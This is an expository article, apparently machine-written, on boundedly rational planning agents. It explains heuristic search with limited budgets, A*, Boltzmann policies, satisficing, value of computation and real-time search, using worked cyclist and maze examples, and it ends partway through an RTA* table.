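# Boundedly rational planning agents as heuristic search with a limited budget

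## Plans, policies and the limits of computation

A boundedly rational planning agent is a mathematical model of someone or something that pursues a goal without being able to work out a complete plan in advance. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the agent searches ahead until a limited budget runs out, carries out a partial plan toward a promising intermediate point, and searches again. Most of the ideas in this model are decades older and come from economics, psychology and computer science.

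### States, actions and values

A cyclist wants to get from home to the railway station in a town with four junctions: home, market, bridge and station. The market is two minutes from home and lies in the direction of the station, but the road from there to the station winds around a goods yard and takes another nine minutes. The bridge is four minutes from home and four minutes from the station. All the roads run both ways.

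A state describes everything about the situation at one moment that matters to the problem. For the cyclist, it is the current junction. An action takes the agent from one state to another and has a cost. The cyclist's actions are rides along a road, and their cost is measured in minutes. The goal is the state, or set of states, that the agent wants to reach. Some problems need more detailed states. In Doors, Keys & Gems, a maze game that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use as a test, each key is used up when it opens a door, so a state has to record the player's position, the keys in hand and the doors already open.

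The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on, with costs counted as negative rewards. In Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, for example, a car must reach a goal on a hill and receives a reward of −1 at each step until it arrives, so the value of a position is minus the number of steps left. Likewise, the value of home is −8 for a cyclist who takes the best route.

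Many models also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. If the only reward is for reaching the goal, a state's value falls geometrically with its distance from the goal.

### One route or the whole map

A plan is a sequence of actions from the current state toward the goal. The cyclist's plan is to ride to the bridge, then to the station. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The cyclist's best policy contains the same two moves and a third, which is to ride on from the market, since going on takes nine minutes and turning back takes ten. The cyclist needs this third move only after taking a wrong turn and ending up at the market. A cyclist with only the plan would have to stop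 there and think again.

Policies are useful mainly because an action can have several possible results. The standard model of this uncertainty is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) defines a solution to such a problem as a policy, because no single route covers all the states the agent may reach.

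Because a policy covers every state, there can be too many policies to search exhaustively. *Agent Spaces* (2021) notes that the number of possible policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. The cyclist chooses between two roads at each of three junctions, so there are eight possible policies. With two actions in each of 125 states, there are about 4 × 10^37.

Finding the best policy doesn't require trying every one. The usual method, value iteration, starts with a guess at the value of every state and updates these values in repeated sweeps. For each action available in a state, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next, and the highest total becomes the state's new value. When the values stop changing, the best action in each state is the one with the highest total. Another method, linear programming, solves any Markov decision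 problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

But this size includes the number of states, and a problem with d variables, each taking n values, has n^d states. Richard Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates how long one sweep of value iteration would take on a machine that performs a billion operations a second. A wind-farm problem with six variables has about 120,000 states and would take three minutes. A macroeconomic model with ten variables has 10^10 states and would take about 32,000 years.

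Those figures assume that any state might follow any other, so each update has to sum over all states. If every action has one certain result, as on the cyclist's map, a sweep over 10^10 states would take a couple of minutes. Every action also has one certain result in the test problems of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, but some of these problems have far more states. The smallest, in which a taxi carries a passenger across a small grid, has 125. The maze game and a puzzle of stacking lettered blocks into words have about 10^5 each, and a problem in which an intruder may mount various attacks on up to ten servers has about 10^30. At one operation per state, the same machine would need around 3 × 10^13 years to sweep the intruder problem once, more than two thousand times the age of the universe. Standard value iteration often failed to converge on the test problems even after a million iterations,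 so the team used variants that sample states instead of visiting them all.

*Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) likewise describes exact optimal policies as often prohibitively difficult to find in computer games and robotics, and trades some precision for speed. Another approach is to plan only from the current state instead of computing a full policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the running time of one such method, which does not depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with the number of steps the method looks ahead. The agent can reduce this running time by looking fewer steps ahead.

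### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Economists faced the same difficulty in their model of the rational person. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon explained that the classical theory required a chooser to attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know which outcomes each alternative would bring, or at least their probabilities. Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people do these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed treating limits on computation as constraints on the problem, just as an animal's top speed constrains what it can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term "bounded rationality" to a 1957 work by Simon.

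Simon's main simplification was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, divided by an aspiration level. Someone selling a house, for example, may decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. To set the best acceptance price for each day, the seller would need to know the probability distribution of offers on all future days. Without this information, the seller can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. In general, the aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. An agent can also respond to failure by looking at more alternatives. Simon called an organism more persistent the more it relied on this rather than on lowering its aspiration level.

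In a companion paper of 1956, Simon turned to the environment in which choices are made and introduced the term "satisficing" for the behaviour. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, 2018) describes satisficing as what people with limited cognitive resources do when they settle for the first acceptable option instead of holding out for the best one.

Simon used chess to show how much work a player can save by looking for a good move rather than the best one. From a middle-game position, the next sixteen moves, eight by each side, can be played in roughly 10^24 legal ways. A player who only wants a good move can pick one that seems to lead to a clearly won position and then check the opponent's replies to that move only. Simon tried this on two positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each. Two positions are a small sample, and he offered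 the whole scheme as a conjecture from common experience, with the empirical work still to be done. But the saving is so large that it would still be large if the estimate were off by many orders of magnitude.

The 1955 paper also contains an early form of the method the planning agent depends on. A player who cannot follow the game to its end can stop at a planning horizon and count the "goodness" of the position there as part of the pay-off. The player has to estimate this goodness, because calculating it exactly would require carrying the strategy past the horizon. Simon observed that discounting helps because it makes errors in the estimate matter less.

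### The Boltzmann policy

A more common way to model imperfect choice leaves the perfect calculation in place and adds randomness to the action. The result is the noisily rational policy, or Boltzmann policy, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same shape. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The probability of the action is

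P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches the optimal one.

The cyclist at home can take the bridge road, which has a value of −8, or the market road, which has a value of −11. With β = 1, the odds in favour of the bridge are exp(−8) to exp(−11), or about 20 to 1, so the cyclist takes the bridge with probability 0.95. With β = 0.1, the odds fall to exp(0.3) to 1 and the probability to 0.57. The probabilities depend only on the three-minute difference between the routes, multiplied by β, so they would be the same if both routes were an hour longer.

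The formula is also called softmax, and many authors write it with a "temperature" equal to 1/β. It can apply to more than physical actions. Callaway and colleagues, for example, use it to model which piece of information a planner looks at next. As a model of action, however, it relies on the values Q(s, a), which must be computed first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who use Boltzmann policies for comparison, had to run value iteration separately for every goal the agent might have. Researchers also disagree about whether errors in choosing actions are a good model of failures in planning.

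### Heuristic search and A*

Computer scientists developed heuristic search to find a single good route when searching the whole map would take too much computation. A heuristic h(s) is a quick estimate of the remaining cost from state s to the goal. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced the classic algorithm, A* (pronounced "A-star"), with the example of finding the shortest road route between two cities. The heuristic in that example was the airline distance, since no road can be shorter.

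A* keeps a list of states that it has found but not yet examined. To examine a state is to work out which states lie one action beyond it and add them to the list, each with the cost c(s) of the cheapest path to it so far. At every step the algorithm examines the state on the list with the lowest estimated total cost,

f(s) = c(s) + h(s).

If the search algorithm finds a lower-cost path to a state it has already reached, it updates that state's cost. It stops when the state it selects is a goal, then traces the path backwards from the goal.

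For the cyclist, h is the time it would take to ride straight to the station at full speed: six minutes from home, four from the market and three from the bridge.

| Step | State examined | States on the list afterwards, with f = c + h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home (f = 0 + 6 = 6) | Market 2 + 4 = 6; bridge 4 + 3 = 7 |
| 2 | Market (f = 6) | Bridge 7; station 11 + 0 = 11 |
| 3 | Bridge (f = 7) | Station 8 + 0 = 8 |
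| 4 | Station (f = 8) | None; the search ends |

The heuristic first directs the search toward the market, which is close to the station in a straight line. After the second step, A* has a complete route of eleven minutes. It continues because the bridge, with a value of 7, could still lead to a faster route, and the next step finds the eight-minute route.

That correction works because the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the true length of the remaining path. (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael called the algorithm admissible, but today the word usually describes the heuristic.) They proved that A* always finds a shortest path with such a heuristic. Until the search is over, some state on a shortest path is on the list with the correct length of the path so far, and since h does not overestimate, the state's f is no higher than the length of the whole path. A goal reached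 by a longer route has a higher f, so the algorithm cannot select it first. If the cyclist wrongly estimated that the bridge was eight minutes from the station, the bridge's f would be 12, A* would select the station at 11, and the cyclist would take the longer route.

A second theorem, about search effort, also requires the heuristic to be consistent, meaning that the estimate at one state must never exceed the cost of getting to another state plus the estimate there. Ties aside, any other algorithm that guarantees a least-cost path and uses no more information must then examine every state that A* examines. Setting h to zero everywhere satisfies both conditions and keeps the guarantee, but it gives the search no information about where the goal lies, so the search typically examines many more states.

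Hart, Nilsson and Raphael were willing to give up the guarantee. For the road problem, they suggested using the sum of the east–west and north–south distances to the goal, which takes less arithmetic than the airline distance but is sometimes an overestimate. The search would then usually, though not always, find the shortest route, often after examining fewer cities. None of these choices limits the total work. A* stops when it selects a goal, and in a large problem with a poor heuristic it may have to examine an enormous number of states first.

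## The budgeted search agent, step by step

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agent runs A* with a limit on how many states it may examine, and searches again after each partial plan. The limit varies randomly between searches. The order in which the search examines states also varies randomly, but usually much less.

### From goal to action

The model generates behaviour one time step at a time. It has four parts, where the sign ~ means "drawn at random from":

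Goal: g ~ P(g)

Plan update: pₜ ~ P(pₜ | sₜ, pₜ₋₁, g)

Action: aₜ ~ P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ)

State transition: sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The agent draws a goal g once and keeps it. At time t it is in state sₜ and still has the plan pₜ₋₁ from the step before. It updates that plan to pₜ and takes the action aₜ, which leads to the state sₜ₊₁. The goal appears in the plan update but not in the action line, so it affects what the agent does only through the plan. (A fifth line adds noise to what an onlooker sees. It matters for goal inference, the purpose for which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built the model.)

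To look ahead, the agent needs a model of what its actions do. This model represents each state as a list of facts and numbers, and each action by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. For instance, to stack block A on block B, the agent must be holding A, and B must have nothing on top of it. Afterwards, A is on B and the agent's hand is empty. A goal is one or more facts that the agent is trying to make true, such as having the blue gem.

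### When the agent searches and when it does not

A short program called UPDATE-PLAN carries out the plan update. It receives the time t, the current state, the old plan and the goal, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the old plan covers the present moment. The plan fails this check if it has fewer than t steps, or if the agent is now in a state that the plan did not anticipate for step t.
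2. If the plan fails the check, the program draws a search budget B at random.
3. It runs the planner from the current state toward the goal, with the heuristic h, the search noise τ and the budget B. The planner returns a complete plan if the search reached the goal and a partial plan if it did not.
4. It appends the new steps to the old plan.
5. If the old plan passes the check, the program keeps it as it is. It draws no budget and does no search.
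6. It returns the plan.

A second program, SELECT-ACTION, looks up step t of the plan and returns the action listed there for the current state. This lookup is deterministic, so once the agent has a plan, it never takes a different action by accident.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate this with a run of five time steps, in which the agent takes five actions and searches twice. At the first step, the agent draws a budget, searches, and finds a plan of two actions. At the second, it copies the plan unchanged. The plan has run out by the third, so the agent draws a new budget, searches again, and finds three more actions, which last until the end of the run.

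If the agent reaches an unexpected state in the middle of a plan, it searches again, as a cyclist would who set out for the bridge but ended up at the market. (The pseudocode only appends the new steps. A working program must also drop the rest of the old plan, which starts from a place the agent never reached.) This lets the agent cope with some randomness in the world and some errors in its model of it. But the agent only checks whether it is in the state it expected. As long as it is, it follows its partial plan to the end, even when a new search would have made it turn back.

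### The search budget

The budget B is the number of states the agent may examine in one search, the start included. The agent draws it from a negative binomial distribution, which has two parameters, r and q. Imagine tossing a biased coin that comes up "continue" with probability q and "stop" with probability 1 − q. Each "continue" adds one state to the budget, and the r-th "stop" ends the tossing. The probability of a budget of exactly k states is

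P(B = k) = C(k + r − 1, k) (1 − q)^r q^k,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The mean is rq/(1 − q).

In their main experiments, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used r = 2 and q = 0.95, which gives a mean budget of 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38 states. With r = 2, the probability of a budget of k is (k + 1)(1 − q)² q^k. This is 19 × 0.0025 × 0.397 = 0.0189 for a budget of 18 and 20 × 0.0025 × 0.377 = 0.0189 for a budget of 19. These two budgets are the most likely, and they are only about half the mean because the distribution has a long tail. About one search in ten has a budget below 10, and about one in thirty has a budget above 100.

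The team also generated behaviour with other settings, to see whether an observer who assumed the standard ones could still infer the agent's goal. The budgets that follow from them differ a great deal:

| r | q | Mean budget | Most likely budget | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 38 | 18 or 19 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 18 | 8 or 9 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 3 or 4 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 19 | 0 | 60% |
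| 4 | 0.95 | 76 | 56 or 57 | over 99% |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call r and q measures of the planner's persistence. They point out that with r above 1 the budget distribution peaks at intermediate values, so the agent seldom makes very long plans, which take a lot of search to find, or very short ones, which help little. With r = 1 the most likely budget is zero.

The budget limits how many states the search examines, not how long the plan can be. A search that heads straight for the goal can produce a 37-step plan by examining 38 states, while one that spreads out in all directions may get only three or four steps from the start on the same budget. The draw also doesn't depend on the situation, so an agent at a confusing junction gets, on average, the same budget as one in an empty corridor.

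### Which state comes next, and where the plan ends

Where ordinary A* takes the state with the lowest estimated total cost f, this agent chooses at random, with a preference for low f:

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/τ).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each state's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the states on the list. The formula has the same form as the Boltzmann policy, but it determines how the agent picks the next state to think about, not which action it takes. The search becomes A* as the search noise τ approaches zero, and gets closer to picking states uniformly at random as τ grows.

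If one state's f is 1 lower than another's, the odds of choosing it over the other are exp(1/τ) to 1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used τ = 0.1 as their standard, which makes the odds about 22,000 to 1. In a maze where every step costs 1 and the heuristic counts whole steps, this noise does little except break ties, so most of the variation between runs comes from tie-breaking and the random budget. At τ = 0.5, the highest value they tried, the odds are about 7 to 1, and the search sometimes expands the state with the higher f.

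The 2020 paper describes this as a choice among "successor" states, which could be read as only the neighbours of the state just examined. According to the documentation of SymbolicPlanners.jl, Zhi-Xuan's software library for this kind of planning, the search chooses among all the states on the list, so it can drop one branch and return to another that it left earlier.

When the budget runs out, the partial plan leads to the last state that the search selected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues justify this rule by noting that the last state probably has a low f if the heuristic is informative and the noise is low. Here "low" means low compared with the other states still waiting on the list. With no noise and a consistent heuristic, f never falls from one selection to the next, so the last state's f is at least as high as that of every state examined earlier, but the search has already looked beyond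 those states.

### A maze with a dead end

We can follow the agent by hand in a small maze with two rows of five cells. Each step costs 1. The agent starts at S, and its goal is G. The number after each cell is its heuristic value h.

| S (4) | L1 (3) | L2 (2) | L3 (1) | G (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (5) | R2 (4) | R3 (3) | R4 (2) | R5 (1) |

A wall separates the two rows except at the ends, where S opens onto R1 and R5 opens onto G. Another wall separates L3 from G. For an agent at S facing the middle of the grid, the left branch (L1 to L3) dead-ends next to the goal, and the right branch (R1 to R5) reaches the goal in six steps.

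The straight-line heuristic counts the steps to G along the rows and columns as if there were no walls. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used the same kind of estimate in their maze game. It is admissible and consistent, so A* with an unlimited budget would find the shortest route. But here it makes the dead end at L3 look close to G, giving it a value of 1 when the real distance is nine steps.

Suppose first that there is no noise and that B is 3 in every search. From S, the agent can go to L1, with f = 1 + 3 = 4, or to R1, with f = 1 + 5 = 6. It selects L1 and then L2, which also has an f of 4. With S, that makes three states, so the search stops and the agent walks to L2. The next searches go like this:

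| Search | Cells examined, with f | The agent walks to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S (4), L1 (4), L2 (4) | L2 |
| 2 | L2 (2), L3 (2), L1 (4) | L1 |
| 3 | L1 (3), L2 (3), L3 (3) | L3 |
| 4 | L3 (1), L2 (3), L1 (5) | L1 |

The fifth search starts from L1 and repeats the third, and the sixth repeats the fourth, so the agent moves back and forth between L1 and L3 forever. It turns back because it examined L3 in the second search and found nothing beyond it. But each new search starts with the original heuristic values, so the dead end looks just as promising the next time the agent is at L1.

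With B = 10, the first search examines S, L1, L2 and L3, all with an f of 4. The only cell left on the list is R1, with an f of 6, and from there the search follows the right branch cell by cell. The tenth cell it selects is G, so the agent has a complete plan and walks the six steps without searching again.

Other budgets fall on one side or the other of a fairly sharp line:

| B | First plan ends at | What the agent does afterwards |
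|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | Never moves |
| 2 | L1 | Shuttles between L2 and L3 forever |
| 3 | L2 | Shuttles between L1 and L3 forever |
| 4 | L3 | Shuttles between S and L3 forever |
| 5 | R1 | Reaches G or keeps going back, depending on how it breaks ties |
| 6 to 9 | R2 to R5 | Finds G in a second search, six steps in all |
| 10 | G | Needs no second search |

Raising the budget from 2 to 4 only makes the agent walk further up and down the same corridor. The search always uses the first four states of its budget on S and the left branch, so only states beyond those four can reveal the route to the right. A more accurate heuristic that accounted for the walls would send the agent right at once.

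With noise at τ = 1, the probability that the agent selects L1 first is exp(−4)/(exp(−4) + exp(−6)) = 0.88, which leaves 0.12 for R1. If B is still 3, the first plan ends at L2 with probability 0.78, at L1 or R1 with probability 0.10 each, and at R2 with probability 0.01. The agent therefore starts down the right branch about one time in eight, and even then it may turn back, since from R1 the cells S and R2 have the same f. Noise lets the agent escape a trap that would otherwise hold it forever and eventually reach G, but the journey takes about 450 steps on average.

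A varying budget can also help the agent escape the dead end. The agent in the 2020 paper draws a new B for each search, while this example fixes B at 3 for simplicity. With the standard r = 2 and q = 0.95, the first search finds the whole route 90% of the time, but lowering q to 0.8 reduces this to 32%. Even then, an agent that has walked into the dead end will sooner or later draw a budget large enough to see past it. In Doors, Keys & Gems, the larger budget may come too late, because a short-sighted partial plan can use up a key that the agent needed for another door.

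### From plans to policies

The team has changed the agent since 2020. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) kept the limited search and added two other sources of error: the agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, and it may carry out an action it did not intend. Since a larger change in 2023, the agent keeps a policy that it improves by searching as it goes along, instead of making a plan and following it.

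The method is called real-time heuristic search and goes back to the computer scientist Richard Korf. In the later version, the agent typically does the following at each time step:

1. It searches around its current state, up to a budget of B states.
2. It uses the result to correct its estimates h for the states it has examined, and stores them.
3. For each available action, it adds the cost of the action to the stored estimate for the state the action leads to. This gives Q̂(s, a), the estimated cost of reaching the goal by way of that action.
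4. It picks an action with probability proportional to exp(−β Q̂(s, a)), which is the Boltzmann formula with a minus sign because Q̂ is a cost.

There are several ways to make the correction in the second step. One of them, from a method called Real-Time Adaptive A*, needs only a subtraction. If the search ended at state e, then every state s that it examined before e gets the new estimate

h(s) ← f(e) − c(s).

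When the search selected e, no state on its list had a lower f. If the heuristic is consistent, no route from the start to the goal can cost less than f(e). Getting from the start to s costs c(s), so getting from s to the goal must cost at least f(e) − c(s). The documentation of SymbolicPlanners.jl also describes a more thorough correction, which works backwards from every state still on the list. It gives more accurate estimates but takes more computation. Both methods keep a consistent heuristic consistent, so the corrected estimates never exceed the true costs.

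The agent in the maze lacked stored estimates. Suppose it now stores them, searches with B = 3 from its current cell at every step, and always takes the action that looks best. It still walks to L2 first. From there it examines L3 and then L1, where the search ends with f = 4. The estimate for L2 rises from 2 to 4, and the estimate for L3 from 1 to 3. Both are still too low, since the true distances are 8 and 9, but the agent now keeps the new values. As it moves, the estimates on the left rise until the right branch looks better. The agent reaches G in 10 steps if it breaks ties in favour of the right branch, and in 18 otherwise. The agent of 2020 never reaches G with the same budget and heuristic.

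The later version also changes the source of the randomness. In the 2020 agent, the budget and the order of the search are random, and the agent carries out the resulting plan exactly. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes a deterministic search with a fixed budget, so all of the agent's randomness comes from β. Because the agent has a probability for every action in the states around it, an observer can also score a single odd move as unlikely without guessing which partial plan might have contained it.

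How bounded such an agent is depends on its settings, which have varied widely. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) modelled a person and a robot who share a goal in a version of the maze game. They defined the policy in terms of the cost of the best possible plan and described the pair as noisily optimal. This policy is noisily rational, and the program used search only to compute those costs as needed, which is faster than working out a value for every state in advance.

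Much the same holds for the maze experiments of Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, in which a robot helps a person whose goal it has to infer. They ran a search from each state next to the current one, with a budget of 2^18 (262,144) states per search. With that much search and a good heuristic, they could estimate the optimal values in close to real time. They also tried the method on household tasks such as laying a table, but large budgets caused unpredictable delays and small ones made the estimates unstable. For those tasks, they replaced the search with a formula, worked out by hand, that counts the objects still to fetch and the movements still to make.

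The budget was much smaller in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, where people watched an agent stack lettered blocks and guessed which word it was spelling. The team tried seven budgets from 5 to 500 and had the agent search at every step or every second step. They also compared A* with breadth-first search, which examines the nearest states first without using the heuristic. They chose B = 100, a search at every second step, and breadth-first order to match the human guesses as closely as possible within a reasonable running time. Larger budgets generally gave a closer match, and A* did slightly worse than breadth-first search. These results concern how people interpret someone else's actions, so they are at most indirect evidence about how people plan their own.

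In *Research Statement*, Zhi-Xuan (2024) describes the key insight of this work as modelling people as planners who look only a limited way ahead before they commit to an action, and who sometimes fail for that reason. This describes the 2020 agent well, but it fits the later one only when B is small compared with the problem. When B is 262,144 states in a small maze, the agent hardly ever reaches the limit, and nearly all its mistakes come from the randomness in its choice of action.

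## When to stop searching and how much of the plan to carry out

A random draw sets the 2020 agent's search budget before each search, so nothing the agent finds while searching can change it. The agent then follows its partial plan to the end. An agent could instead stop searching when more search no longer seems worth the time, and carry out only as much of the plan as it has reason to trust.

### The value of a computation

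In 1989 the computer scientists Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a search as an action with its own costs and benefits. Thinking costs time, and it pays only if the agent ends up choosing a better move. Write U(a) for the agent's current estimate of the value of action a, and U′(a) for the estimate it will have after a further computation. The value of that computation is

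VOC = E[maxₐ U′(a)] − maxₐ U(a) − cost,

where E is the average over what the computation might reveal. The agent keeps performing the computation with the highest VOC. When none has a positive VOC, it stops and takes the action that looks best. A computation that is certain to leave the same action on top has no benefit, however much it sharpens the estimates.

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) give an example small enough to work out by hand. An agent has three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and the third has a known value. The agent can find out exactly what the first or the second is worth, but each check subtracts 0.2 from its payoff.

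Suppose the third option is worth 1. The second is also worth 1 on average, so an agent that chooses without looking gets 1. If it looks at the second option, half the time it finds 1.75 and takes it, and half the time it finds 0.25 and takes the third option instead. That averages 1.375, so the look has a VOC of 0.375 − 0.2 = 0.175. Other values of the third option give different results:

| Value of the third option | Best average without looking | VOC of looking at the first | VOC of looking at the second |
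|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The agent should start by examining the first option in the top row and the second option in the middle row. In the bottom row it should choose at once, since nothing it could find would change its choice. The two uncertain options are the same in every row, so whether they are worth examining depends on the alternative. A budget drawn in advance cannot reflect this.

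The table gives the value of each look, assuming the agent stops searching afterwards. Russell and Wefald used this single-step assumption to keep the calculation manageable, but also showed that it does not hold in general. In the top row, looking at the second option seems to lose 0.2. But an agent that found 0.25 there would go on to look at the first option, and including that further look raises the VOC to 0.0125. The assumption causes a more serious error in the maze with the dead end. Moving left looks best there until the search examines the last cell of the left branch and finds it closed. Left still looks best after examining any one of the earlier cells, so an agent that valued each examination as if it were the last would have no reason to start.

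Hay and colleagues proved that an agent relying on the single-step estimate may stop too early but never too late, because whenever another computation is worthwhile by that estimate, it is also worthwhile under the optimal rule. They also limited the number of simulations worth running in a simple case, where an agent must choose between an option that succeeds with a known probability λ and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes. The optimal agent runs at most λ(1 − λ)/k − 3 simulations, where k is the utility lost by running one simulation as a fraction of the utility gained from success. With k = 0.01, the limit is 22 simulations if the known option succeeds half the time and 6 if it succeeds 90% of the time.

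Other problems have no such limit. Suppose the unknown success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3 and the known one is 1/2. After equal numbers of simulated successes and failures, the agent is exactly as unsure as it was at the start. If running a simulation was worthwhile then, it is still worthwhile now, however many the agent has already run. An optimal agent can therefore keep simulating for any length of time, although very long runs are extremely unlikely and the average length is finite.

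### Approximations in programs and people

Calculating the VOC also takes computation, and an agent that calculated the best use of every moment would have no time left to search, so programs have to approximate it. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) describes a program for the board game Othello that estimates the VOC of examining a single additional position. It played against alpha-beta search, the standard method for such games, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips positions that cannot affect the result. Both used the same formula to judge positions.

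Against an opponent that looked two moves ahead, each side won eight games, and Russell's program examined about 9,300 positions to the opponent's 45,000. Against an opponent that looked six moves ahead, Russell's program won six games to two and examined about 76,000 positions to the opponent's 4.6 million, or roughly one-sixtieth as many. Eight games are too few to show which program plays better, but the difference in positions examined is far too large to be due to chance. These counts don't include the time Russell's program spends estimating the VOC.

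Callaway and colleagues tested whether people's planning follows such a rule. Participants planned a three-move route through a network where every location hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, they could click on locations to reveal their values, losing one point per click. The clicks made the planning visible, and the problem was small enough for the researchers to compute exactly which click was best next, or when it was best to stop.

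The 51 participants in the first experiment earned 6.5 points per problem on average, about 70% of what the optimal planner earned. Almost all of the shortfall came from their planning, since in 98.6% of the problems they took the best route given what they had uncovered. Of their planning choices, 45% were suboptimal, but most of these mistakes did little harm, since the choices still achieved 86.8% of the highest possible VOC. When people departed from the optimal plan, they clicked on the wrong location in 65.5% of cases, stopped too early in 28.3%, and stopped too late in 6.3%.

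People also tended to settle for a less attractive route after many clicks than after few, although their behavior was noisy. The optimal planner does the same because there is less left to discover, but a planner with a fixed aspiration level would not. When the largest gains and losses were at the end of the route, 95% of first clicks went to the possible final locations, and when they were at the start, 99.7% went to the first step.

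The optimal planner predicted the clicks in the first experiment better than the five other fitted planning strategies, but the log probability it gave to the data was only about 11% better than that of a model of random clicking. A strategy related to the single-step estimate, which valued each run of clicks along a route as if planning ended there, did worse than every other model except random clicking, so stopping too early may not mean that people use the single-step estimate. The task also charged an exact price for each step of thinking and displayed the results on a screen, so people may manage their thinking less well when they have to do it in their heads.

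### Setting the budget in advance

A designer can also measure how much search a task needs and then fix the budget. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Planning Is Enough?* for planners that use a world model, a neural network that predicts from camera images what an action will lead to. The budget for these planners counts sequences of actions rather than states. A typical planner tries 300 sequences in the model, keeps the most promising, generates 300 similar ones, and repeats this for 30 rounds, so it scores 9,000 sequences before the agent moves.

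The team started with a small budget and compared it with the full one on the same practice runs. They accepted the first budget for which they were 95% confident that the success rate would fall by no more than 2 percentage points. They repeated this for 16 combinations of planner and task. The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block into position and steering an arm to a target.

The accepted budgets averaged 30% of the full budget and ranged from 3.3% to 80%. In fresh test runs, success rates fell by at most 2 percentage points for 14 of the 16 combinations. The other two, both on the block-pushing task, fell by 6 and 3 points. Each combination had 100 test runs, so a loss of 2 points means two more failures, which could easily be chance. On one task, the smallest budget failed in 12 practice runs where the full budget succeeded, and succeeded in 10 where the full budget failed. The difference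 was only 2 points, but the team estimated a 50% probability that the true loss was within 2 points.

With one planner, cutting the budget for the arm task to 3.3% raised the success rate from 85% to 100%. A possible reason is that a world model has errors, and a long search may find sequences that succeed in the model only because of them. In the VOC formula, more thinking cannot lower the expected quality of a decision, leaving aside the time and compute it uses, but this holds only if the agent's beliefs are accurate.

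A planner can behave differently at two search budgets and still succeed equally often. On the block-pushing task, one planner succeeded in 96% of practice runs with either 8 or 30 rounds of search, but the first action it chose with 8 rounds differed from the one it chose with 30 in all 100 runs. A designer who kept adding rounds until the chosen action stopped changing would have added search without raising the success rate. Using practice runs to set the budget suits a designer who has the resources to do them and expects the same task again, but it gives the agent the same budget in easy and difficult situations.

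### One move at a time, with a memory

The total amount of search depends on the budget for each search and on how often the agent searches. An agent that carries out only the first action of its plan searches most often. In 1988 Korf, in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, gave a reason for doing so: the later steps of a partial plan rest on heuristic estimates, and a search from the next state may recommend something else. His algorithm Real-Time A*, or RTA*, repeats four steps:

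1. For each neighbour of the current state, it looks up a stored estimate of the remaining cost. If there is none, it searches a fixed number of steps beyond the neighbour and takes the lowest estimated total cost that it finds there.
2. It adds the cost of moving to that neighbour.
3. It moves to the neighbour with the lowest total.
4. For the state it has just left, it stores the second-lowest total.

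The second-lowest total is what the journey would cost if the agent came back and tried the next-best way. In the maze with the dead end, RTA* behaves as follows when it looks no further than the neighbouring cells:

| Move | From | Totals for the neighbours | Goes to | Stores for the cell it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | L1 4, R1 6 | L1 | 6 |
| 2 | L1 | L2 3, S 7 | L2 | 7 |
| 3 | L2 | L3 2, L1 8 | L3 | 8 |
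| 4 | L3 | L2 9 | L2 | ∞ |
| 5 | L2 | L1 8, L3 ∞ | L1 | ∞ |
| 6 | L1 | S 7, L2 ∞ | S | ∞ |
| 7 | S | R1 6, L1 ∞ | R1 | ∞ |

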